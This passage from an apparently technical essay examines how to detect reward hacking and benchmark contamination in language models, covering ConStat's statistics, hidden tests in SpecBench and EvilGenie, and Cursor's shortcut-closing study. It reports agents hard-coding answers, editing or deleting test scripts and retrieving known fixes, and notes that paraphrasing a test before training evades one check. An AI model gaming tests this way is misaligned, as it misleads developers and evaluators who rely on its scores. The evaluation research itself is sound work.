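Freiesleben suggests basing the network initially on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used hierarchy of human cognitive abilities, partly because people will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. The results so far are discouraging. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into abilities from this theory but, Kearns reports, could not obtain an acceptable fit. Kearns concludes that theories of human cognition cannot simply be carried over to language models. The expectation that unrelated abilities will have zero correlation is also hard to meet when all the subtasks correlate positively, as they do in Kearns's data. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may turn out differently, but advises doubting the benchmarks before the theory because benchmark design is still immature.

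When correlations do not match expectations, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or both. Campbell and Fiske list similar possibilities for two tests that fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Reward hacking adds another possibility, that both tests measure the trait well in most models but one of them has stopped doing so in the model under examination. Validity evidence from other models cannot rule this out, because a test that worked for fifty models can fail for the fifty-first if developers trained that model on the test.

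Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least a necessary condition. That may be an adequate defence when the aim is to describe what models can do. But detecting reward hacking means finding out whether a score rose because the capability rose or because of an exploit, which is a causal question. In the invented matrix, leaked answers to both mathematics tests brought every correlation closer to what a network would predict. Settling such a case requires evidence about how the model produced its answers, such as the stored results in the fake C compiler.

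## Predicting a model's score from a second benchmark

To judge a single model, an evaluator has to predict its score on the training metric from its score on the sibling measure.

### Raw scores and new test sets

Many comparisons set two percentages side by side without predicting one from the other. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and zero on the newer DeepSWE. The article took this as a sign that some mid-tier models' scores had been inflated on easier and possibly contaminated tests. That may be right, but scores span about 70 points on DeepSWE, compared with 30 among the leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 32% on DeepSWE. A weaker model could plausibly solve nothing on DeepSWE and still legitimately score 39% on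 the easier test. Checking this would require knowing how clean models that score about 39% on SWE-Bench Pro do on DeepSWE.

Zero is also a poor score to predict from, because models of quite different ability can all get it. Scores near 100% have the same problem. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials-science benchmark, but differed by 18.7 points on the newer benchmark *FrontierMat* (2026).

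The best-known evidence that a lower score on a second benchmark need not mean cheating comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark on which researchers had competed for most of a decade. They followed the original procedure closely, but accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, now called ImageNetV2. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and an improvement on the old test set went with a larger improvement on the new one. If years of competition had fitted the models to the old images, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

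Zhang and colleagues did something similar for language models with GSM1k, their fresh version of GSM8K. This time the drops of up to 8% were uneven, and many of the leading models of 2024 lost little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems also tended to drop further, though only loosely (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). The uneven drops point to exposure to GSM8K more than to a difference in difficulty. But a small increase in difficulty would barely lower the scores of strong models that get nearly everything right, so the leaders' steady scores don't rule out that GSM1k is slightly harder.

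### How ConStat makes the prediction

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) objected that the GSM1k comparison had no statistical test and that slight differences between the two problem sets might explain part of the drops. Their method adds a test and corrects for differences in difficulty. They call a model contaminated if, relative to other models, it does significantly better on a benchmark than on a similar one. They therefore estimate the gap whatever its cause, including leaked items or picking the best of many versions of a model by benchmark score. The benchmark under suspicion corresponds to the training metric, and their reference benchmark corresponds to the sibling measure.

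Dekoninck and colleagues first chose 20 reference models from established developers, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi, and ran each on both tests. They added an imaginary model that guesses at random, which is certain to be clean and sets the low end of the scale.

Next comes matching by percentile. If a model does better than 70% of the reference models on the sibling measure, the method expects it to do better than 70% of them on the training metric too. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the share of reference models at or below a given score on the training metric and the sibling measure, the gap for model $i$ is

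$$G_i = S_{i,1} - F_1^{-1}\big(F_2(S_{i,2})\big)$$

The inner function turns the sibling score into a percentile, and $F_1^{-1}$ turns that percentile into a score on the training metric. Unlike a linear conversion, this method also works when the relationship between the two tests' scores is nonlinear.

In practice, matching by percentile means sorting the scores on each test and pairing lowest with lowest, second-lowest with second-lowest, and so on. Here is an invented example with five reference models:

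| Reference model | Sibling measure | Training metric | Training-metric score of equal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| C | 50 | 22 | 29 |
| D | 65 | 41 | 41 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 60 |

Model B's score of 35 is the second lowest on the sibling measure. The second-lowest score on the training metric is model C's 22, so a sibling score of 35 corresponds to a training-metric score of 22.

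A handful of matched pairs would give a prediction that jumps from one step to the next. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore draw a smooth curve $\hat H$ through the pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, choosing the one that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(y_k - \hat H(x_k)\big)^2 + \lambda \int_0^1 \hat H''(x)^2\,dx$$

The sum penalises distance from the points, and the integral penalises bending. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When $\lambda$ is zero the curve passes through every point, and as $\lambda$ grows the curve approaches a straight line. Generalised cross-validation sets $\lambda$ by estimating how well the curve would predict points left out of the fit.

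The invented scores lead to the figures that Dekoninck and colleagues use to illustrate their method. For a model that scores 60% on the sibling measure, a straight line between the matched pairs for C and D predicts 37% on the training metric. If the model actually scores 72% on the training metric, it exceeds the prediction by 35 points, while its two raw scores differ by only 12.

Some of those 35 points could be luck in the choice of test items or reference models. The researchers estimate how much with a bootstrap. They resample the items and reference models at random, allowing repeats, then refit the curve and recompute the gap. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of gaps. The 95% lower bound is twice the original estimate minus the 95th percentile of this distribution. If that percentile were 45, the resampled gaps would sometimes exceed the estimate by 10 points. The estimate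 may exceed the true gap by as much, so the lower bound would be 25.

The p-value comes from the same distribution. For the hypothesis that the model has no gap, it is the share of resampled gaps that are more than twice the estimate. In the illustration, 0.01% of resampled gaps are above that threshold of 70 points. An evaluator can also test whether the gap exceeds a minimum other than zero, such as 5 points.

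Because the scores are sorted, the matched pairs always form a rising curve, even if the two tests rank the models in completely different orders. A neat curve is therefore no evidence that the sibling measure predicts well. Checking that requires the unsorted scores, which show how far the reference models themselves lie from their predictions. In the table, for example, model B is 7 points above the curve and model C is 7 points below it, though neither has reward hacked.

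### Reworded questions, new questions and other benchmarks

What a gap means depends on the sibling measure. Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

| Sibling measure | What a gap suggests | Their term |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model learned the exact wording | Syntax-specific contamination |
| New questions of the same sort | The model learned these questions, but not how to answer others like them | Sample-specific contamination |
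| Another benchmark for the same task | The model's skill is limited to this benchmark's kind of question | Benchmark-specific contamination |

They consider memorised wording the worst case and benchmark-specific contamination by far the mildest, because even small differences between two benchmarks can affect a model's score.

The experiments used GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense inference). GPT-4 Turbo reworded the questions and wrote around 1,000 new ones for each benchmark. All but MMLU were also paired with another benchmark for the same task: GSM8K with MathQA, ARC-Challenge with SciQ, and HellaSwag with LAMBADA.

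Using a language model to write the questions introduces some errors, but most are harmless. A wrong answer key lowers every model's score by about the same amount, so the curve accounts for it. However, the model that wrote the questions probably finds them easier than other models do, so its score on the sibling measure would be too high and could hide a gap.

### Deliberately contaminated models

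To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated Llama 2 and Phi-2 by fine-tuning them on benchmark questions, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the share of contaminated examples. They discarded nine of the 70 resulting models whose training had ended at a spike in the loss. That left 46 trained on the original questions and 15 trained on reworded ones.

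When the second benchmark used reworded questions, ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. When it used new questions, ConStat detected 60 of all 61 models (98.4%). The best of the older methods, which look for signs that a model has memorised test items, detected 84.8% and 70.5% respectively. Even this comparison favours the older methods, because the researchers tuned their thresholds on questions known to be clean. The only other method that needed no such tuning detected 21.7% and 16.4%.

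ConStat also estimated the size of the gap accurately. Each model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the difference between its scores on the two halves measured its true gain. ConStat's estimates explained 94% of the variation in these gains. It clearly overestimated the gain for three models, all of which had perfect scores on the questions they had seen, which limited how much they could gain.

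On GSM8K, whether the check caught a model depended on the choice of second benchmark. Reworded questions missed all the models that had trained on reworded data or had gone through the data only once, and no others. Anyone can therefore evade that check by paraphrasing the test before training on it. Among the models that the reworded questions caught, the estimated gap was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions, so some of what these models had memorised carried over to the paraphrases. The new questions missed only a version of Phi-2 trained at a low learning rate, for which the true effect was about 5 points.

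All 61 models had been trained on test material, so the 98.4% detection rate doesn't measure how often ConStat would wrongly flag an uncontaminated model. Fine-tuning a small model directly on a test is also about the easiest case to detect, because the gain is large and concentrated on particular questions.

### The 36-point gap of Phi-2

False positives are easier to study in models that nobody contaminated on purpose. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their reference models against the others. The ordinary version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had the largest gap between its actual and predicted scores. It scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36.4 points above the roughly 22.5% predicted from its MathQA score. The 95% lower bound on the gap was 26.5 points, and the p-value was under 0.01%.

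The researchers doubt that this is ordinary inflation. GSM8K lets a model write out its working before it answers, but their version of MathQA was multiple choice and required an immediate answer. A small model trained mainly to reason step by step would lose its main strength there. Phi-3-mini, a later model of the same family, had a gap of 16.3 points on the same pair of tests. Much of both gaps may be a method effect. A low p-value can't exclude this, because it only rules out luck in the choice of items and models, and a difference in answer format can produce a gap as repeatable as one from a leaked test.

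Another result supports the format explanation. Phi-2 did not stand out when the second benchmark consisted of new questions in the style of GSM8K, so it had not simply memorised the test. But Microsoft could still have trained it on a lot of similar material, which would help with new GSM8K-style questions and not with MathQA. The format explanation is therefore plausible but not established. A direct check would be to let every model write out its working on MathQA and see how much of the gap remains.

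The top three 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, were a more convincing case than Phi-2. They had gaps above 10 points on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when the sibling measure was another benchmark. Unlike Phi-2, they also had gaps of about 9 points when the sibling measure was a set of new GSM8K-style questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection may have caused the gaps. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and developers often made new ones by merging existing models and keeping the settings that scored best.

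### When the reference models are contaminated

The method measures a model's inflation relative to the reference models, so it misses any inflation that the model shares with them. If every reference model had gained 10 points on the training metric from leaked items, the curve in the illustration would predict 47% instead of 37%, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to 25. A model that had gained only the same 10 points would have no gap.

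Dekoninck and colleagues consider this error tolerable because it makes the test more cautious, and because relative performance is enough for choosing between models. The error does make the test more cautious when the reference models had exposure to the training metric. But if they had exposure to the sibling measure instead, which is possible when it is an old public benchmark, the error has the opposite effect. The reference models would reach 60% on the sibling measure with less ability than that score normally requires. The curve would then predict too low a score on the training metric, and a new model whose scores reflect its ability would appear to have a gap.

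Testing each reference model against the rest helps to find the worst cases. With new questions as the sibling measure, four results stood out:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Gap | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 Instruct 70B | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 | 1.3 |

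The researchers dropped the Mistral model, which also had fairly low p-values on the other two benchmarks, and kept the two Llama models to avoid increasing false alarms later. This is a reasonable compromise, but this kind of cleaning can only find models that differ from the others. If most models have trained on a benchmark, the one that stands out may be one that hasn't.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 coding tasks and altered versions of them. DeepSeek's model fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, a drop of 13.3 points, while Kimi's fell 15.8 points. With only 89 tasks, the difference between the two drops is well within chance, so Kimi's drop would hardly look unusual if DeepSeek's model were the reference. Either both models had fitted the original tasks to a similar degree or the altered tasks are harder, and comparing only two models cannot show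 which.

Public base models, which developers release before any further training, may also have memorized benchmark items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four of them on 20 benchmarks and counted an item as leaked if the model wrote it out in full, with the answer, when the item was nowhere in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average score of the four, 85.2%, but the lowest, 68.6%, when leaked items received zero credit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

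Giving no credit for leaked problems overstates the effect of contamination, because a model can often solve a problem that it has also memorised. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K problems right and about 87% of the others. Some of the others may be leaks that the researchers missed, so the true advantage from leakage could be larger than 5 points, but it is probably much smaller than the drop from 91% to 17% under the zero-credit rule. The exact number matters little for choosing reference models, because anyone who picked the strongest of the four base models would have picked the most contaminated one.

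### Testing many models at once

With 20 reference models, four benchmarks and up to three kinds of sibling measure, Dekoninck and colleagues had 220 possible tests. If no model had a gap and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 11 tests would give false alarms. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately to each benchmark and kind of sibling measure. For 20 models, the procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.25% times its position in the list, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. On HellaSwag with new questions, the two lowest p-values were 0.24% and 0.41%. Both counted as significant because 0.41% is below the 0.5% limit for second position.

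The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below 5%, but it corrects only for the tests entered into it. If an evaluator tries five sibling measures for one model and enters only the result with the largest gap, the procedure doesn't correct for the other four tests.

### How small a gap can a comparison find?

The contaminated model that escaped detection had gained about 5 points, and a rough calculation shows why gains of that size are hard to find. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly on each of two tests with 300 items. The standard error of each score, its typical deviation due to the choice of items, is

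$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{300}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The two errors are independent, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.3^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 3.3$ points. A two-sided test at the 5% level flags an observed gap larger than 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of being flagged (80% power), the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The smallest gap the comparison can reliably detect is therefore $2.8 \times 3.3$, or about 9 points.

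So far this assumes that honest models lie exactly on the curve. They don't, because every model is a little better at one test than at the other for reasons unrelated to hacking. Write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of honest models around the curve and $n$ for the number of items per test:

$$G_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n} + \tau^2}$$

With $\tau$ at 3 points, the smallest detectable gap for 300 items rises from 9 points to about 12. More items reduce the first term under the root but leave the second alone:

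| Items per test | Honest models exactly on the curve | Honest models scatter by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| 300 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 3,000 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 8.4 |

Adding more items cannot reduce the smallest detectable gap below about 8 points. Beyond about a thousand items, an evaluator gains more from using a second benchmark that predicts honest models' scores more accurately.

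An evaluator who ignores the scatter and allows only for the choice of items would wrongly flag about 15% of honest models with 300 items per test, and just over half with 3,000, because the larger test is precise enough to detect harmless differences between models. ConStat's bootstrap does not fully prevent this. Resampling the reference models shows how uncertain the curve's position is, but not how far a single honest model tends to lie from it. The option to test against a minimum gap above zero can account for that distance if the evaluator sets the minimum based on how far the reference models lie from the curve.

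The two HellaSwag gaps of 3.1 and 3.4 points would be unremarkable if uncontaminated models typically missed their predicted scores by 3 points on that comparison. However, Meta had reported contamination of Llama 2 on HellaSwag, so at least one of the gaps seems to reflect real contamination, and the typical error may be smaller than 3 points.

ConStat tests for gaps in only one direction, which lowers the figures of 9, 12 and 8 points to about 8, 11 and 7.5. Rewording the same questions also lowers the figures, because a selection of questions that happens to suit a model still suits it after rewording. If results on the two versions of a question correlate at 0.5, the 9 points fall to 6.5.

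A steep curve instead raises the smallest detectable gap. If one point on the sibling measure corresponds to two on the training metric, errors in the sibling score count double, and the gap rises from 9 points to about 14. Screening many models also reduces sensitivity. With 3 points of scatter, screening 20 models for one hacked model at the stricter level of 0.25% raises the smallest detectable gap from 12 points to about 17.

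### Rankings and scores

Percentile matching uses only the order of the reference models on each test, so it works best when that order is stable. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Hardt argues that rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. One example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

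Hardt does not extend this confidence to language models. All the ImageNot models learned from the same data, but language models' training data is unknown, and a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This makes the comparison fairer without anyone having to find out what each model was trained on, but it only works if the evaluator can train the models.

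When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders, a further weakness that Hardt traces to voting theory. An evaluator who wants a stable curve should therefore compare single tests rather than combined rankings. Hardt has since published a book of the same title (2025), and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes the present state of benchmarks as fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

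A ranking can also stay the same when scores are inflated. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the altered coding tasks, although both lost more than 13 points. Similarly, a model that already leads will still lead if it gains 10 undeserved points. Rank alone is therefore too coarse for detecting hacking, and how far each model's score is from the curve matters more.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tested eight current models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of a coding benchmark in which open-source maintainers write the grading criteria. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to score at all. The last column of the table gives each model's distance from a straight line fitted to every model except SWE-2, treating version 1.1 as the training metric and version 2.0 as the sibling measure.

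| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 | −0.1 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 3.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 | −0.6 |

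Kimi K3 has the largest raw drop, followed closely by SWE-2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After conversion, Kimi K3 is where one would expect for a model of its strength, and SWE-2 is the only outlier. SWE-2 is also the only model that moves more than one place in the ranking, from third to sixth.

This is only a reason to look more closely at SWE-2. Seven models are few for fitting a curve, and leaving out the outlier after seeing the data makes it look more unusual. The two versions of the benchmark also measure slightly different things. Cognition gave more weight in the new one to thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one, and SWE-2 may just be weaker at that.

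Sometimes a second benchmark supports a gain on the first. The company Mercor trained GLM-4.7 on the development set of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of agent tasks, and the model rose from 17th to 4th on that benchmark's leaderboard. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the trained model on three held-out benchmarks. It improved on all three, including by 5.7 points on APEX, a test of professional reasoning, so the training evidently taught it something general. It is harder to judge whether the whole rise was real without knowing how much better other models ranked 4th do on APEX than models ranked 17th.

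Rankings also changed on a current benchmark when its tests were strengthened. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests and then adding tests to catch them. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and all of the top 30 agents changed rank. One agent moving from 30th place to first would be enough to change all 30 ranks, but the former leader fell to fifth and the third-place agent to eighth, so the weak tests had inflated some agents' scores much more than others'.

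## Hidden tests and sealed versions of the same task

The closest sibling measures use the same task. Evaluators either check the same work with tests that the agent never sees, or rerun the task after closing a known shortcut. Most then subtract one score from the other, without the reference models that ConStat requires. A gap can mean that the agent gamed the visible score, or that it tried honestly and fell short.

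### Single features and their combinations

For *SpecBench*, which appeared in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues set 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. An average task has 59 visible tests, each of a single feature, and 93 hidden tests, most of which combine features. The gap for a program $c$ is

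$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

where $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of hidden ones. This is a raw difference, with no conversion between the two scales.

The researchers ran three coding tools (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) about 2,000 times in all. Each tool worked inside a search loop that repeatedly prompted it for a better program and ran the visible tests on the result. When Claude Code's visible scores were near 100%, its hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower under all three search procedures. As searches ran longer, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often grew.

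Gaps were also larger on larger programs. Zhao and colleagues report that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code (28 in the abstract). The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.21, so program size leaves most of the variation unexplained. The worst-case gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

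"Size" here is the length of the reference program, which is the same for every run on a task, so the 2,000 runs provide only 30 data points on size. Some of the trend could also come from the programming language, since seven of the nine short tasks are in Python and the long ones are all in C or Go.

### Inability or hacking?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign of "the agent gaming the proxy". They therefore read the larger gaps of models with lower MMLU scores as evidence that less capable models tend to hack more.

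A lack of ability would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent gets every feature to work on its own, and any two features work together with probability $q$. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs, so the program passes it with probability $q^6$ if the pairs are independent. A strong agent with $q = 0.97$ passes 83% of the hidden tests, and a weaker one with $q = 0.9$ passes 53%. Both score 100% on the visible tests, so their gaps are 17 and 47 points, although neither has gamed anything. By the same reasoning, gaps should be larger on larger programs, because more features must work together. Zhao and colleagues explain the effect of size in much the same way.

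Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that inability was the more common cause. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features worked only in isolation, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models wrote fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features worked only in isolation. Zhao and colleagues write of the database that could not group joined tables that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

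One could still defend the label, since the looser definition of reward hacking does not require intent and a developer who trusts the visible score is misled either way. But the remedy differs, because a developer can switch to a stronger model if the agent lacks the skill, whereas a stronger model may be better at finding exploits.

The researchers got some evidence on the cause of the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible suites and leaving the hidden suites unchanged. On the database task, which has only 11 hidden tests worth 9 points each, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could build a more coherent database once the visible tests checked for it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

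Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap did not change in some cases because the combinations were hard to implement. That explanation is incomplete if the visible scores include the added tests. An agent that cannot combine features should fail the added tests too, which would lower its visible score and narrow the gap. A gap that stays wide would mean that the agent passed the visible combinations but failed the hidden ones, which looks more like fitting the program to particular tests.

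The C compiler task also shows that a small gap is reassuring only when the visible score is high. Agents using AIDE, one of the search procedures, had gaps from 0 to 99 points on this task, with a median of 55. The gaps of 0 came from compilers that did not work at all.

Honest work can also have a gap well above zero. The compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points. Even that may be too low as a baseline, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite that had guided the compiler's development. If the compiler passes all 150, it scores about 66% on the other 149, a gap of about 31 points.

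The fake compiler that stored answers is a much clearer case of hacking, because its hidden score fell to zero while its visible score rose. The agent had already written a better program, so inability cannot explain the fall. Comparing successive versions of a program is therefore more informative than looking only at the final gap between visible and hidden scores. Another useful control would be to have the same agent work from the specification without visible tests. If its hidden score were no higher, the visible tests had not made its program worse, and the gap would mostly reflect inability.

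### Hidden tests compared with judges

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked hidden tests against human judgement in *EvilGenie*. Their benchmark, first released in November 2025, has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems. The agent gets a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases with their answers, and a script that runs the tests. It can edit everything in the folder, so it can copy answers into its program or rewrite the tests. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

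They also used a detector for edits to the test files and had language models judge the final program. Human reviewers then examined the flagged runs and separated reward hacks, such as stored answers or altered tests, from heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem. One heuristic solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones.

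The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On nine problems the tests reject some correct answers or contain an error. The other 145 problems gave 435 runs, and the published percentages convert to these counts:

| Reviewers' verdict | Passed all tests | Failed only hidden tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
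| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |

In the remaining five runs, Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed, which made no difference to the score.

If a program that passes the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test counts as an alarm, four of the nine alarms were false. Of those four programs, three were too slow and one missed an edge case, and each failed only one hidden test.

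The hidden tests missed three of the five hacks, but none of those three led to an undeserved pass. In two of them, Claude stored answers for so few cases that it failed the visible tests as well. (The paper's text mentions three such failures, but its table implies two.) In the third, Gemini altered the test script, but its program was also correct under the original script.

The three heuristic solutions that passed everything are a more serious failure, because they received full credit without solving the problem. The hidden cases came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of error. Ten cases is also a small sample, and a heuristic that is right on 95% of such cases has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* differ in kind from the visible ones, so they should catch more programs like these, but they should also produce more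 gaps that are not caused by reward hacking.

Hacking was far more common on the nine faulty problems, with nine hacks in 27 runs. Five of the hacks failed only the hidden tests, one failed the visible tests, and three passed both sets. Across all 154 problems, the hidden tests flagged 14 solutions: seven hacks, three heuristic solutions and four honest errors.

Gabor and colleagues preferred the judges to the hidden tests. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. The hidden tests added little to what the judges found, so the researchers left them out when they later tested ten models in a common setup. They still recommend hidden tests as a first filter that takes little compute, and note that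 an agent cannot change the tests' results with text addressed to the judge.

The evidence for judges is thin because the comparison covered 308 runs by Codex and Claude, with only 12 positive cases. GPT-5 missed two of the 12, both on a problem with an incorrect test case that the judges could not see. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from about 2% to 48%. The human reviewers also looked at only 27 cases, mostly ones that a judge or an automatic check had flagged, and apart from spot checks they assumed the rest were legitimate. A hack that every check missed would therefore count as legitimate, which makes all the methods look better than they are.

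Contest programs are also short and easy to read. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks, which found the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with their 1%. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of hacks in TRACE, a collection of 517 agent transcripts with 54 kinds of hack.

A judge looking for tricks would probably approve the faulty database program too, because it contains no trick. Hidden tests are better suited than judges to finding programs that don't work, but less suited to finding illegitimate methods. On the 145 sound problems, for example, Claude passed the visible tests on 70 and all tests on 64, a gap of 4.1 points. Honest errors accounted for a third of that gap. The reviewers found hacks or heuristic solutions in 33 of Claude's runs, or 23%, but most of those programs failed the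 visible tests and so didn't raise its score.

### Closing a known shortcut

Hidden tests could just be harder than the visible ones. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping the same tests and removing a shortcut. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes such a study at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5.

Cursor used SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, whose tasks are real bugs that developers of public projects have already fixed. In the standard setup, an agent could find the fix on the web or in the project's version history. One agent could not reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq because the installed copy was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution. The strict setup removed the version history and blocked network access except to approved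 sources of software packages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard to strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard to strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% to 73.0% | 91.2% to 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% to 54.0% | 79.2% to 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | drop of under 1 point | 76.3% to 76.1% |

Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, using a standard setup and a strict one that closed the shortcuts. The highest effort setting is "max". Opus 4.6 (max) rose from 15th place in the standard setup to 8th in the strict one, and Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last. Opus 4.8 (max) led Opus 4.6 (max) by 14.8 points in the standard setup but by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. The GPT models' scores generally dropped less, by between 1 and 4 points.

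Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Jain uses them to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But the study also reflects badly on Cursor, because its model Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain acknowledges this and says the company does not consider the model's standard score on that benchmark reliable.

The drop is only a rough measure of hacking. Part of it may come from losing legitimate help, such as documentation, when the web is blocked, but the strict setup cannot remove a fix that the model remembers from training. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Agents made more attempts to hack when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used old copies of the tasks, and the maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later version history from their copies.

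Cursor also counted the lookups directly, so the count can be compared with the score gap on the same benchmark. An auditing agent read the transcripts of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 (max) on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. If all these successes had depended on retrieval, closing the shortcuts would have cut the score from 87% to about 32%, but it fell only to 73%. So when the model retrieved a fix, it could apparently have solved the bug without it roughly three times out of four.

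### Counting cheats directly

A count shows how often agents cheat, in which runs and by what means, while the gap between the two measures shows how much of the score depends on it, if nothing else differs between them. The figures for Opus 4.8 show that neither the count nor the gap can be worked out from the other.

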